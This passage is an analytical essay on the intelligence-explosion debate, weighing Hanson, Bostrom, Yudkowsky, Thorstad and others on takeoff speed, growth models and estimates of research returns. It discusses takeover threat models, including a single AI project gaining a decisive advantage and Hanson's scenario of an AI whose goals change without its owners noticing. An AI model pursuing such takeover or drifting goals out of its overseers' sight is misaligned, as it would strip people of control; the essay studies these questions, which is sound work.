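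In chapter 4 he had already separated a project's own effort from the rest of the world's, and said a single project usually has only a small fraction of the relevant research ability. In chapter 5 he writes that followers can copy the leader, and that governments may tax it, break it up or take it over. He then explains why these pressures might fail. A follower who falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's advances well enough to use them. Human organizations also leak secrets and waste effort because their members want different things, whereas the parts of an AI could all work toward the same goal.

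He even states the disagreement about modules. He says a system with many parts that people must tune to work together would probably need a large project, while one that depends on a few basic principles might be within reach of a small team. He doesn't say which kind of system he expects.

Hanson's real, narrower question was how one project could become better at improving software than everybody else put together. Bostrom says less about this, and what he says doesn't settle it. Most of his reasons for expecting quick progress apply to every project, because any AI that can read could read the internet, and any company can buy computers. Finding a missing insight could put one project ahead, but only until the insight leaked or somebody else had the same idea.

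The crossover doesn't help either, because it depends only on work on that one system. An isolated project's AI passes the crossover as soon as it does more of that work than the project's staff, even if the rest of the world is doing a thousand times as much work on other systems.

Bostrom therefore discusses the issue without answering it. In November 2014, Hanson added a note saying that Bostrom gives no argument for expecting an explosion and assumes that his readers already find it likely enough. That goes too far, because Chapter 4 does contain an argument, though a weak one.

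Hanson also makes the book's claim sound more extreme than it is. He quotes Bostrom's definition of a moderate takeoff as one that takes months or years, but ends by attacking the premise that a project could take over the world "within a few weeks". He says Bostrom expects delays between projects like the "years and decades" between countries that built nuclear weapons or rockets. Bostrom bases his argument on the gap between the leader and its nearest follower, which was between one month and five years in his six examples, though decades did separate some of the countries.

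### How much can a project do with its lead?

Shulman (2011), who had written guest posts for the 2008 debate, used the same kind of evidence before Bostrom did. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the American project and Britain had taken part in it. Shulman argued that if an intelligence explosion sped up progress enough, a similar gap between countries would let the leading one secure a monopoly.

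How much is enough? In the discussion under Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a participant quotes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make it a $10 trillion enterprise, roughly an eighth of the world economy in 2014. Growing 10,000-fold takes just over 13 doublings. If the project has to fit them all into its lead over the nearest rival, Bostrom's examples give these speeds:

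| Technology | Gap between leader and nearest follower | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 60 months | 4.5 months |
| Fission bomb | 49 months | 3.7 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months | 2.7 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months | 9 days |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months | 9 days |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month | 2 days |

Hanson accepts some of these speeds for the world as a whole. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting the economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, to double every few months or faster after some future transition. A project with a lead of three to five years could reach the 10,000-fold mark if it alone grew that fast, but Hanson objects that everybody else would be growing fast too.

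Bostrom gives an example to show that a moderate takeoff could still have one winner. One project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. Its rival is six months behind, so the two takeoffs overlap, but the leader finishes three months before the rival reaches the crossover. The example is consistent, but Bostrom chose all three numbers, and he assumes that neither project learns anything from the other.

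A project also doesn't have to produce half the world's output to win. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 7* argued that it could aim at something smaller, such as the armed forces of several countries, or steal what others made. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it rob them.

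### What Bostrom's sympathetic readers thought

Grace, who ran the reading group, and Christiano weren't hostile to Bostrom, who thanks both in his acknowledgements. But Grace said she didn't think the argument for a quick takeoff, as she had reconstructed it in *Superintelligence 6*, held. She thought its most controversial step was the claim that growth either becomes explosive before the crossover or reaches the crossover soon, and she pointed readers to Hanson's review.

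She also built a small model of two projects, each starting at a tenth of the world's size. One supplies all its own improvements, so it begins at the crossover and takes off quickly. The other relies mostly on the world's help and doesn't reach the crossover until it is as large as the world. A week later she noted that before the crossover most improvement comes from outside, which suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast. This applies Hanson's point about feedback to Bostrom's model.

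The commenter who objected that promising projects don't usually come to rival the rest of the world also called the chapter's case for a faster takeoff "weak" and asked for numbers. The commenter said that Bostrom hadn't given enough reason to believe his conclusion, not that it was false.

Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast rise in ability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everybody. Without such a rise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He said a small company could jump ahead if AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the economy, because a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then own 90% of them. He thought this fairly unlikely.

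### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky had taken up the question in 2013, a year before Hanson's review. If knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, he asked, why doesn't the most advanced country keep pulling further ahead? He answered that ideas cross borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily adopt what others had already discovered. Human ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements didn't spread to other apes.

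He then described two extremes. In a local explosion, a few secretive projects use such different designs that they can't easily share improvements, and one of them finds an algorithm that the others lack. That project's ability rises so steeply near the end that a one-week lead is enough to shut down every competitor. In a global explosion, many similar AIs trade improvements, and each gains more by selling a discovery than by hiding it. Projects that fall behind can easily catch up.

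Yudkowsky leaned towards the local extreme, in which a single project pulls ahead, mostly because he expected the returns on cognitive reinvestment to be very large. He gave an example that he admitted even he didn't find plausible, in which a simple trick gives its finder superintelligence in five seconds. Nobody else would find the trick in the same five seconds, so trade and copying wouldn't matter.

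The argument is sound if the takeoff lasts five seconds, but it gets weaker as the takeoff gets longer. If two projects double in ability every day, a seven-day lead makes one of them 128 times as capable as the other. If they double every month, the same lead makes it about 18% more capable. Yudkowsky allows elsewhere in the paper that the climb to superintelligence might take months or years. At that speed, the outcome would depend on the factors Hanson listed, such as leaks and shared standards.

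This is still the best answer to Hanson from that period. Yudkowsky presents Hanson's view in its strongest form, identifies the assumption that would defeat it, and says how far he has changed his mind. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms. That and Hanson's argument persuaded him that a global explosion was "not completely unthinkable". Hanson's 2014 review mentions the book that reprints the paper but doesn't respond to the argument about speed.

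Hanson ended the review by asking what he was missing. One reader suggested that a new idea can reorganise existing resources faster than anyone could build new ones, as when the businessman Malcolm McLean moved cargo in standard shipping containers. But rival shipping lines adopted the containers too, as Hanson would have predicted.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, put the probability of the feared scenario at well under 1%. That scenario includes a local explosion, but the AI also becomes an agent and its goals change radically without its owners noticing. The explosion requires a technology that arrives in one large step, improves abilities broadly and stays secret inside one project for a long time. Hanson says each of these is rare and all three together are rarer still. But the secret has to last only as long as the takeoff, so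 long secrecy wouldn't be necessary if the takeoff took weeks, as in the scenario he attacked in 2014.

Hanson concedes that the rise of humans, farming and industry may each have come from a single underlying innovation, but he adds that large parts of the world then grew together each time.

Kokotajlo (2019) replied to people who say, like Hanson, that no project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He argued that a superintelligence could do so after an intelligence explosion, and that even a gradual takeoff could give somebody a decisive advantage. He acknowledged that during the Industrial Revolution there were always several leading countries, which kept one another in check.

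Taking over also requires more than staying ahead. A project that can read everyone else's published work while hiding its own only has to add something to what the world already knows to stay ahead. But its lead is only what it has added, which may be far too little for a takeover.

Events since then have counted against Hanson's view of intelligence and in favour of his view of competition. In 2014 he thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away. He expected progress to come from a great many small improvements. Instead, companies trained large language models by one general method, and they could improve the models' abilities in law, programming and translation together by adding data and computing power.

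But no developer could keep the method to itself. A 2026 test measured how well AI models could speed up programs for Huawei's Ascend chips, which is itself a kind of AI research. Anthropic's Opus 5 came first, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 second and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 third. Yudkowsky's lesser reason for expecting a local explosion, that AI projects used incompatible designs, is now much weaker, as Hanson had argued might happen.

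The close competition doesn't refute Bostrom or Yudkowsky. They expect one project to break away once AI does most of the work of improving itself, and people still do much of that work today. Bostrom also predicted that several projects would advance side by side if the takeoff was slow. Outsiders also can't tell from public models how far ahead a company's unreleased ones are. Still, if an explosion began now, the leader would probably have a short lead and would need one of the faster doubling times in the table to break away.

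Hanson was also right that building such systems would take far more than a small team, but this weakens his objection in one respect. A company that already spends $100 billion needs to grow only 100-fold to reach the $10 trillion the billion-dollar team was aiming for. With a six-month lead, it would have to double every four weeks instead of every two.

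## Did Thorstad refute Bostrom's case, and has he been answered?

Hanson doubted that one project could outgrow everybody else, but he accepted that the whole world might speed up enormously. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the speed-up itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human level. But he argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect their intelligence to grow as fast as an explosion requires.

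Thorstad's paper, published in *Philosophical Studies*, goes through the fourth chapter of Bostrom's book almost reason by reason. It exposes a real gap, because Bostrom explains why a takeoff might start quickly but says little about why it would keep going. However, Thorstad misreads parts of the chapter, and his most striking evidence, an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of research on computer chips, is compatible with an intelligence explosion.

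Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI systems will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He stresses that for this to happen, the growth has to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

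### Five objections to fast growth

Before looking at the evidence, Thorstad gives sustained explosive growth a low probability because it is so unusual, and he wants correspondingly strong evidence to raise that probability. This is fair to Bostrom, who admitted that anything quicker than a slow takeoff has no precedent outside myth and religion. But a thousandfold increase over several years is less extraordinary than one over a weekend, so it needs less evidence.

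His next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but crop yields grew more slowly. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell eighteen-fold, so Moore's law continued only because companies kept adding people and money. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

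Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can be cut without limit and the remaining tenth can't be cut, the program can become at most ten times as fast. Similarly, an AI might design better chips quickly but still have to wait for mines, factories and power stations. Thorstad first says that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in his summary he says that one is enough to halt an intelligence explosion. His example doesn't support the stronger claim, because a laboratory that worked ten times as fast would still do a decade of research in a year.

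Thorstad's objection from physical limits is true but doesn't help his case much. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, they produce heat that is hard to remove, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Bostrom accepts such limits, so Thorstad would have to show that they lie close to human-level intelligence, and the end of one way of making chips doesn't show that.

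Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence works like this, even exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

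This depends on how one measures performance. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a given opponent. Gaining 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, and gaining 800 multiplies them by a hundred. So the same improvement is linear in rating points and exponential in odds, and it isn't clear which scale is the better measure of intelligence.

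The ambiguity also weakens Bostrom's case, since his equation has no unit of intelligence. Thorstad is right to ask defenders of an intelligence explosion what they are measuring and why more of it would give a machine great power. Economists who model the question now often measure how much research a given amount of computing can do. Ord says they are therefore modelling an explosion of labour, which may happen without any single AI becoming more intelligent.

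### Chalmers and Turing

After his five objections, Thorstad turns to the philosophers who defended an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers starts from Good's paragraph and adds the proportionality thesis, the claim that a more intelligent designer can design proportionately more intelligent systems. He supports this by observing that Alan Turing was only slightly better than an average person at designing things, but that Turing's work led to the computer while an average person's led to nothing important.

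Thorstad doesn't deny that the thesis held at some point, but he objects that a single case from the beginning of computing can't show that gains will stay proportional through many rounds of improvement. In Turing's time nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so that period was the least likely to show diminishing returns.

Thorstad also notices that Chalmers moves between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still couldn't have designed a computer. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but then the example fails because Turing's machines couldn't design anything. It also isn't clear that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. These objections are sound, and they show that the argument Thorstad examines gives the thesis almost no support.

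However, Yudkowsky also defends something like the proportionality thesis, which his 2013 report discusses at length. Thorstad cites the report twice and names it, with Bostrom's book, as the source of the best-known argument that AI threatens humanity's existence, but he never discusses the report's claims about growth.

Thorstad explained his choice of opponents in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Into AI Safety. People kept asking him to respond to forum posts and blogs, but he wanted to answer work of academic quality, and he considered Chalmers and Bostrom excellent philosophers who had written about an intelligence explosion. That is a reasonable choice for a journal article, but it limits what he can conclude. He concludes that nobody should yet place substantial confidence in the hypothesis, and to show that,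 he also needed to address Yudkowsky's evidence, even though some of it is weak.

### Does he read Bostrom correctly?

Thorstad finds five reasons in Bostrom's chapter for expecting low recalcitrance. He thinks three of them describe plausible improvements but don't support an explosion:

- Programmers might quickly improve the first brain emulation, but Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns to set in.
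- An AI might read the Library of Congress, but humanity has had the library all along and it has taken us only so far.
- An AI might get more hardware, but decades of hardware growth haven't brought astronomical gains in intelligence, and many experts expect that growth to slow.

Thorstad answers Bostrom convincingly on emulations but less convincingly on the library, because no person has read all of it and Bostrom was asking what a single mind could do if it had. However, language models have improved gradually as they were trained on text from the web, which favours Thorstad.

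Thorstad misses Bostrom's point about hardware. Bostrom meant that a project could run its program on more of the computers that already exist, and a slowdown in Moore's law wouldn't prevent that. A better reply, which Bostrom himself allows, is that the first such program may already need very expensive machines.

Thorstad says the other two reasons only restate the hope that an explosion will happen. The first is that a single missing insight could complete a human-level AI, and he is right that Bostrom gives no evidence for it. The second is the switch between two modes of processing, which Thorstad describes inaccurately. Bostrom argued that general reasoning could improve unnoticed until it overtook the specialised tricks. Thorstad presents this as the claim that an AI might direct its general reasoning towards improving itself.

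In a footnote, Thorstad says that to the best of his knowledge he has covered "every detailed suggestion" in the chapter for low recalcitrance and high optimization power. But he leaves out both the point about the narrow range of human ability and Bostrom's expectation that people will put much more money and effort into AI once it looks promising. The second is the chapter's main reason for expecting optimization power to rise before the crossover.

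The second omission matters because something like what Bostrom described has happened. The host of Into AI Safety puts private investment in AI at about $150 billion in 2024. Investment is not the same as progress, as the reading group's example of renewable energy showed, but a survey of Bostrom's reasons should have included one that has held up so well.

Thorstad also makes Bostrom sound more certain than he was. Bostrom wrote that a fast or medium takeoff "looks more likely" than a slow one, which Thorstad reports as "highly likely". Bostrom is partly to blame, since he wrote earlier in the chapter that a takeoff would "likely be explosive".

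Thorstad's most serious misreading is of Box 4, which Bostrom offered only as an illustration. Thorstad presents it as Bostrom's model of the future and then as a historical argument for hyperbolic growth. He has some grounds for this, because Bostrom compares the assumed rate of improvement with Moore's law. But when Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law kept rising, he doesn't mention that Bostrom had admitted this.

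These corrections don't save Bostrom's forecast. Thorstad's central complaint, that the chapter doesn't show why fast growth would last, still holds, and so do his objections to Chalmers. But his argument that history instead suggests rising recalcitrance contains a mistake.

### What does an eighteen-fold fall show?

Thorstad infers rising recalcitrance from the fall in semiconductor research productivity. The figure of eighteen measures how much more research it took to double the capacity of a chip. But Thorstad defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, which is very different because each doubling adds more units than the last. Going from one million transistors to two million adds a thousand times as many as going from one thousand to two thousand.

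Transistor counts doubled about every two years, so they rose roughly three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. If each doubling took 18 times as much effort by the end, each additional transistor took about 165,000 times less, so recalcitrance measured in transistors fell. Thorstad can still say that recalcitrance rose for intelligence, but only if each doubling of transistors added the same amount of intelligence. His historical argument therefore depends on the same unsettled choice of scale as his fifth objection.

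There is a better way to ask whether diminishing returns would prevent an explosion. Economists who study growth often use this equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·L^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, and L is the amount of research labour going into improving it. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ is usually at most 1, and it is lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work.

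Now suppose that AIs do all the research and that the number of computers is fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A)·dA/dt = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as A rises if λ is greater than β. Economists write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles.

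With λ = 1, ideas get harder to find whether β is 0.8 or 1.4, but growth is explosive only in the first case. If β is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.74 times as much work as the one before. But there are now twice as many researchers, so it takes only 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth is complete after about 5.8 years, and the software is then roughly a thousand times as efficient. If β is 1.4, each doubling takes 2.64 times as much work and 1.32 times as long, so ten doublings take 47 years.

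In a blog post about his paper, Thorstad wrote that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the doublings will steadily slow even if AIs do all the research. A reader pointed out that this is wrong, because the amount of research can grow faster than the difficulty. In the published paper, Thorstad is more careful and claims only that diminishing productivity would put downward pressure on growth.

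The semiconductor figures illustrate the reader's point. An eighteen-fold rise in effort over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the last, and r was about five. If chip researchers had been programs whose number doubled with every doubling of chip capacity, each doubling would have taken about 0.57 times as long as the one before. That couldn't have gone on for long, but the limit would have been the need to build factories rather than the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.

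Thorstad knew of models in which diminishing returns don't stop an explosion. He cites Davidson, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), as arguing for the hypothesis while conceding that research productivity diminishes. Thorstad takes the concession as support for his own position, but if a model can include diminishing productivity and still produce an explosion, diminishing productivity alone is no objection to the hypothesis.

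Davidson's report also suggests why the 1960 population forecast failed. Over the last 10,000 years, world economic growth became much faster because greater output led to more people, who had more ideas. As countries became richer, people began to have fewer children, which broke the loop. AI could restore it if companies spend part of what AI earns on running more AI. Thorstad's example shows that a feedback loop can break, but he needs a reason to think the AI loop would.

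### Weak and strong versions

Tom Davidson and a co-author answered Thorstad directly in *Rebooting the Singularity*, partly by splitting the hypothesis in two. The strong version keeps the sustained, accelerating growth that Thorstad attacks, while the weak version requires only a period of rapid progress after AI can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety, since people might have little time to correct mistakes either way.

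*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position. It calls the most extreme takeoff scenarios highly improbable but a short burst of dangerous progress credible. That concedes a good deal to Thorstad, who never argued that AI would stop advancing.

In the podcast, Thorstad accused people who defend a weak hypothesis of backing away from their earlier claims. He pointed to a 2012 essay collection whose editors defined a singularity hypothesis by accelerating growth and a break in human history. He said a claim without those features may be worth making, but it is "an entirely different claim that needs an entirely different discussion".

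Thorstad is right that someone can't refute his paper by defending a claim he didn't attack. A very modest version of the hypothesis would also abandon Bostrom's claim, because Bostrom's takeoff ends with a machine far more capable than all of humanity. But a rapid takeoff doesn't need an accelerating growth rate. If an AI's ability doubled every month, its growth rate would be constant, but its ability would still grow about a thousandfold in ten months, and Bostrom would call that a moderate takeoff. Thorstad's paper treats long exponential growth as one form of the hypothesis, so a defender who gives up hyperbolic growth may still be defending a claim the paper attacks.

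His paper also raises problems for the claim that the weak version is nearly as worrying. If AI ability rises more slowly or by less, rival projects and governments have more time to compete with the leading AI, and that AI may lack the extraordinary powers Bostrom gives it. Anyone who still expects a catastrophe has to explain how ordinary hacking, money and influence would be enough to destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. And if the danger is further off, it is less obvious that people should spend heavily on preventing it now. Thorstad welcomes arguments that try to do without the singularity hypothesis, but he thinks their proponents have more to prove than Bostrom does.

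He conceded in the same interview that "counter models" of growth exist, mentioning the research group Epoch AI and people at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, but complained that defenders more often gave him new definitions than models. He was also disheartened by *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a rapid takeoff, because he thought its makers were capable of serious research but had relied on a story instead. In these remarks he doesn't respond to the estimates of r, the part of the reply that addresses his paper on its own terms.

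### How good are the estimates of r?

Davidson and his co-author defend the strong version using a growth model like the one above, and look for evidence that r exceeds 1 in software research. They take figures from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for measuring the returns to research.

There are two main ways to get the number. The simple one is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input. For example, the chess program Stockfish became 55% more efficient each year while its developers ran 23% more tests, so r comes out at about 2.4. The fuller way is to fit the whole equation to the data and allow for random variation. The table gives both results, along with the time a thousandfold increase would take if AIs did all the research, λ were 1 and the first doubling took a year:

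| Field | r, fuller method | r, simple method | Years to a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 4.17 | 2.5 or 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 1.66 | 4.1 or 3.9 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.45 | 4.6 either way |
| Linear programming | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 1.51 | 8.1 or 4.3 |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | 2.4 | 21 or 3 |

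The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, and only the one for logic puzzles lies entirely above 1.

A draft of *Rebooting the Singularity* mixed figures from the two methods. It gave 1.51 for linear programming, from the simple method, and 1.58 for reinforcement learning, from the fuller one. It also misprinted the bottom of the range for computer vision as 0.082 instead of 0.82. A reader who checked the source noticed the misprint and pointed out that the fuller method gives 1.077 for linear programming. The co-author corrected the misprint and explained that the draft was meant to use the simple figures throughout, so the figure for reinforcement learning should have been 1.66.

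Both figures for linear programming are above 1, so the correction doesn't reverse the result. But the co-author prefers the simple method because it is less exposed to mistakes in choosing a model, while Erdil and colleagues recommend the fuller one. They say the simple method relies on the same equation and has additional problems. In chess, the field for which they had the best data, the simple method gives a result almost three times as high as the fuller one, and above 1 rather than below it. The fuller estimate isn't statistically distinguishable from 1, so chess doesn't show that an explosion is impossible. Still, the gap between the estimates shows that the simple method isn't a reliable way to tell whether a field is above or below 1.

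For each of the other four fields, they had only one average rate of improvement. They started with a very wide guess about r, centred on 1, and used that rate to adjust it. The estimate for linear programming ended up at 1.08, so the data barely moved the centre of the guess.

They also had to choose how to measure research effort, and for these four fields they counted people who had published papers on the subject. A broader or narrower count could have given a different r. They warn repeatedly that the results are tentative and that nobody can test the equation with so little data.

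Thorstad's evidence has the same weakness. His semiconductor figure comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who also studied the whole US economy and found an r of about 0.32. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to the same US data, they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. They think similar doubts apply to the other fields Bloom's team examined. So the statistics don't establish that ideas are getting much harder to find, or that r is above 1 for AI.

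The same reader also disputed the default assumption in *Rebooting the Singularity* that AI research labour rises in proportion to effective computing power. The reader objected that a thousand copies of one researcher would share the same blind spots, while a thousand people bring different training and ideas. The co-author replied that copies could retrain and specialise, and that each copy is as good as the original, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to settle for less talented people.

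Neither of them had data, but the algebra shows how much this matters. If labour grows as A^γ, with γ less than 1, r must exceed 1/γ for growth to accelerate. With γ at 0.7, the threshold is 1.43. The r for computer vision would be just above that, and the r for linear programming would be below it.

### Do computers and experiments hold research back?

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer than his point about ideas, because AI systems doing research would need computers to test their ideas as well as to run on. Erdil and colleagues note that an estimate that counts only researchers will leave out any contribution that more computing power for experiments made to past progress. Such an estimate may therefore overstate how much the researchers contributed.

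Suppose that labour and experimental computing matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. If the number of AI researchers doubles and computing stays the same, research effort rises by only 41%. Growth then accelerates only if r is above 2, and of the five fields in the table, only logic puzzles would meet that condition on the fuller estimate. Better software would ease this limit by reducing the computing each experiment needs, but some experiments have to be large because they test how large models behave.

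In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) treat the problem more broadly by modelling several sectors whose discoveries help one another and letting higher output pay for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, combining full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this "if task automation advances sufficiently fast".

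Thorstad doubts that condition. If AI does 90% of the work of research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes ten times as fast. At 99% it becomes a hundred times as fast, and at 99.9% a thousand times. So an explosion can get past a bottleneck if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks, and *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* describes what would follow if it did. Whether AI can keep doing this depends on particular tasks, such as choosing which experiments are worth running.

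So far, the tasks left to people limit the speed of research a great deal. In August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development. If that work had once taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger, because this leaves out the help that AI gives people with the other 74%. The share that AI completed was also rising steeply, and if that continued, the condition in the model would soon be met.

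A further limit is how long each cycle of improvement takes. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, better tools around an existing model may take seconds to produce, a better training method takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord doubts that the quickest cycles could go far by themselves, because an AI that kept redesigning its own tools would soon run out of improvements unless the underlying model also improved.

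He therefore expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the loops, become a fast exponential once they can't get any shorter, and eventually level off. So an r above 1, measured over a few years, is only limited evidence about later growth, because returns can change and loops can stop shrinking.

A minimum loop time wouldn't necessarily rule out the takeoff that Bostrom thought likely. If ability could still double every month, the takeoff would be moderate by his definition. If each doubling took at least two years, a thousandfold increase would take at least twenty years, and Thorstad would have been right about the speed.

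## Which version did other researchers and essayists attack?

Thorstad went through Bostrom's chapter almost reason by reason. Better-known sceptics mostly attacked Good or Kurzweil, some in essays that mention Bostrom's book. A few of their objections would also damage Bostrom's argument, although the sceptics never applied them to it.

The comparison below covers five essays. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. "The Singularity May Never Be Near," by the AI researcher Walsh (2016), gives six arguments against runaway growth. Brooks (2017), a roboticist who had run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, listed seven mistakes people make when they predict the future of AI. The technology writer Kevin Kelly published "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" the same year. Chiang (2021), a science-fiction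 author, published "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" in *The New Yorker*.

| Critic | Version named | Cites Bostrom's chapter or Yudkowsky's 2013 report? | Premise attacked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Greaves (2011) | Kurzweil and Vinge | Neither existed yet | Science will understand minds well enough by 2045 | Disputes Kurzweil's date and claims no more |
| Walsh (2016) | Good, Vinge, Kurzweil, Chalmers, Bostrom | Bostrom's book, but not the chapter's argument | Six, including steady returns | Two of the six bear directly on Bostrom's equation |
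| Brooks (2017) | "The Singularity" and an unnamed prophet | No | Progress is exponential; superintelligence arrives suddenly | Mostly a weak man, but one objection would hurt Bostrom |
| Kelly (2017) | Bostrom's graph of intelligence; Kurzweil | Bostrom's book, but not the equation | Intelligence is one unlimited quantity; thinking is enough | Partly a straw man, with a good point about experiments |
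| Chiang (2021) | Good and Vinge | Bostrom's book, by title only | Each mind can design a better one | Sound against Good, a weak man if aimed at Bostrom |

These are prominent essays, not a random sample, so they can't show how common each mistake is among critics in general.

### Allen and Greaves on Kurzweil's date

Allen and Greaves argue against Kurzweil by name. In the extracts collected on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, they allow that a singularity might happen one day but deny that it is near, and in particular that it will come on his timetable.

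AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out Allen and Greaves' reasoning. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves think all three are unlikely by 2045. Even a good scan of a brain would be useless without knowing how its parts behave, and that knowledge isn't growing exponentially. They also describe a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further.

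AI Impacts objects that the essay gives no rates of progress. Even if progress is slow and there is a long way to go, it doesn't follow that researchers will miss a particular date.

Within about a week, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil Responds* that the essay cites only his 2001 article, although he had written *The Singularity Is Near* specifically to answer critics of that article. He says he had already dealt with the objection that software is "stuck in the mud", among others. He is guessing when he suggests that Allen hadn't read the book, but the complaint is fair. Allen and Greaves described his position accurately but didn't address his latest defence of it.

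They assumed that nobody could write the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, a premise that has held up poorly. Companies instead trained large models on text, and still don't understand brains or the models very well. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that by May 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company was adding to its software.

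None of this addresses Good's conditional or Bostrom's chapter, but Allen and Greaves never said they were refuting either. Scott Aaronson was equally open about his target in *The Singularity Is Far*, which he wrote after reading Kurzweil's book. Aaronson later argued against Chollet, so someone can doubt Kurzweil's dates without rejecting an intelligence explosion.

### Chiang on Good's paragraph

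Chiang quotes Good's paragraph in full, including the proviso about keeping the machine under control, which Walsh cuts. He names Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* as books that describe recursive self-improvement, but he returns to what he calls "Good's argument" without discussing any of them.

Chiang compares Good to St Anselm, who defined God as the greatest being anyone can imagine and inferred that God must exist. He thinks both arguments rely too much on a definition. This isn't quite fair to Good, who didn't use his definition to show that people could build an ultraintelligent machine. He spent most of his paper on how they might do it. The definition supports only the claim that such a machine, if it existed, could design machines.

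Chiang is more convincing when he argues that one round of improvement might not lead to many. Suppose somebody with an IQ of 300 could raise other people's IQs to 200 but no higher. That would be an amazing achievement, but it wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion. Good didn't show why the first round would lead to more.

Chiang also says that if intelligence worked as Good's argument requires, we should see successes at lower levels of intelligence. People with IQs of 130 should be able to raise someone else's from 70 to 100, and they can't. But nobody can edit the wiring of a human brain the way programmers can edit a program. The better comparison is with AI researchers, who have been improving machines less capable than themselves for decades.

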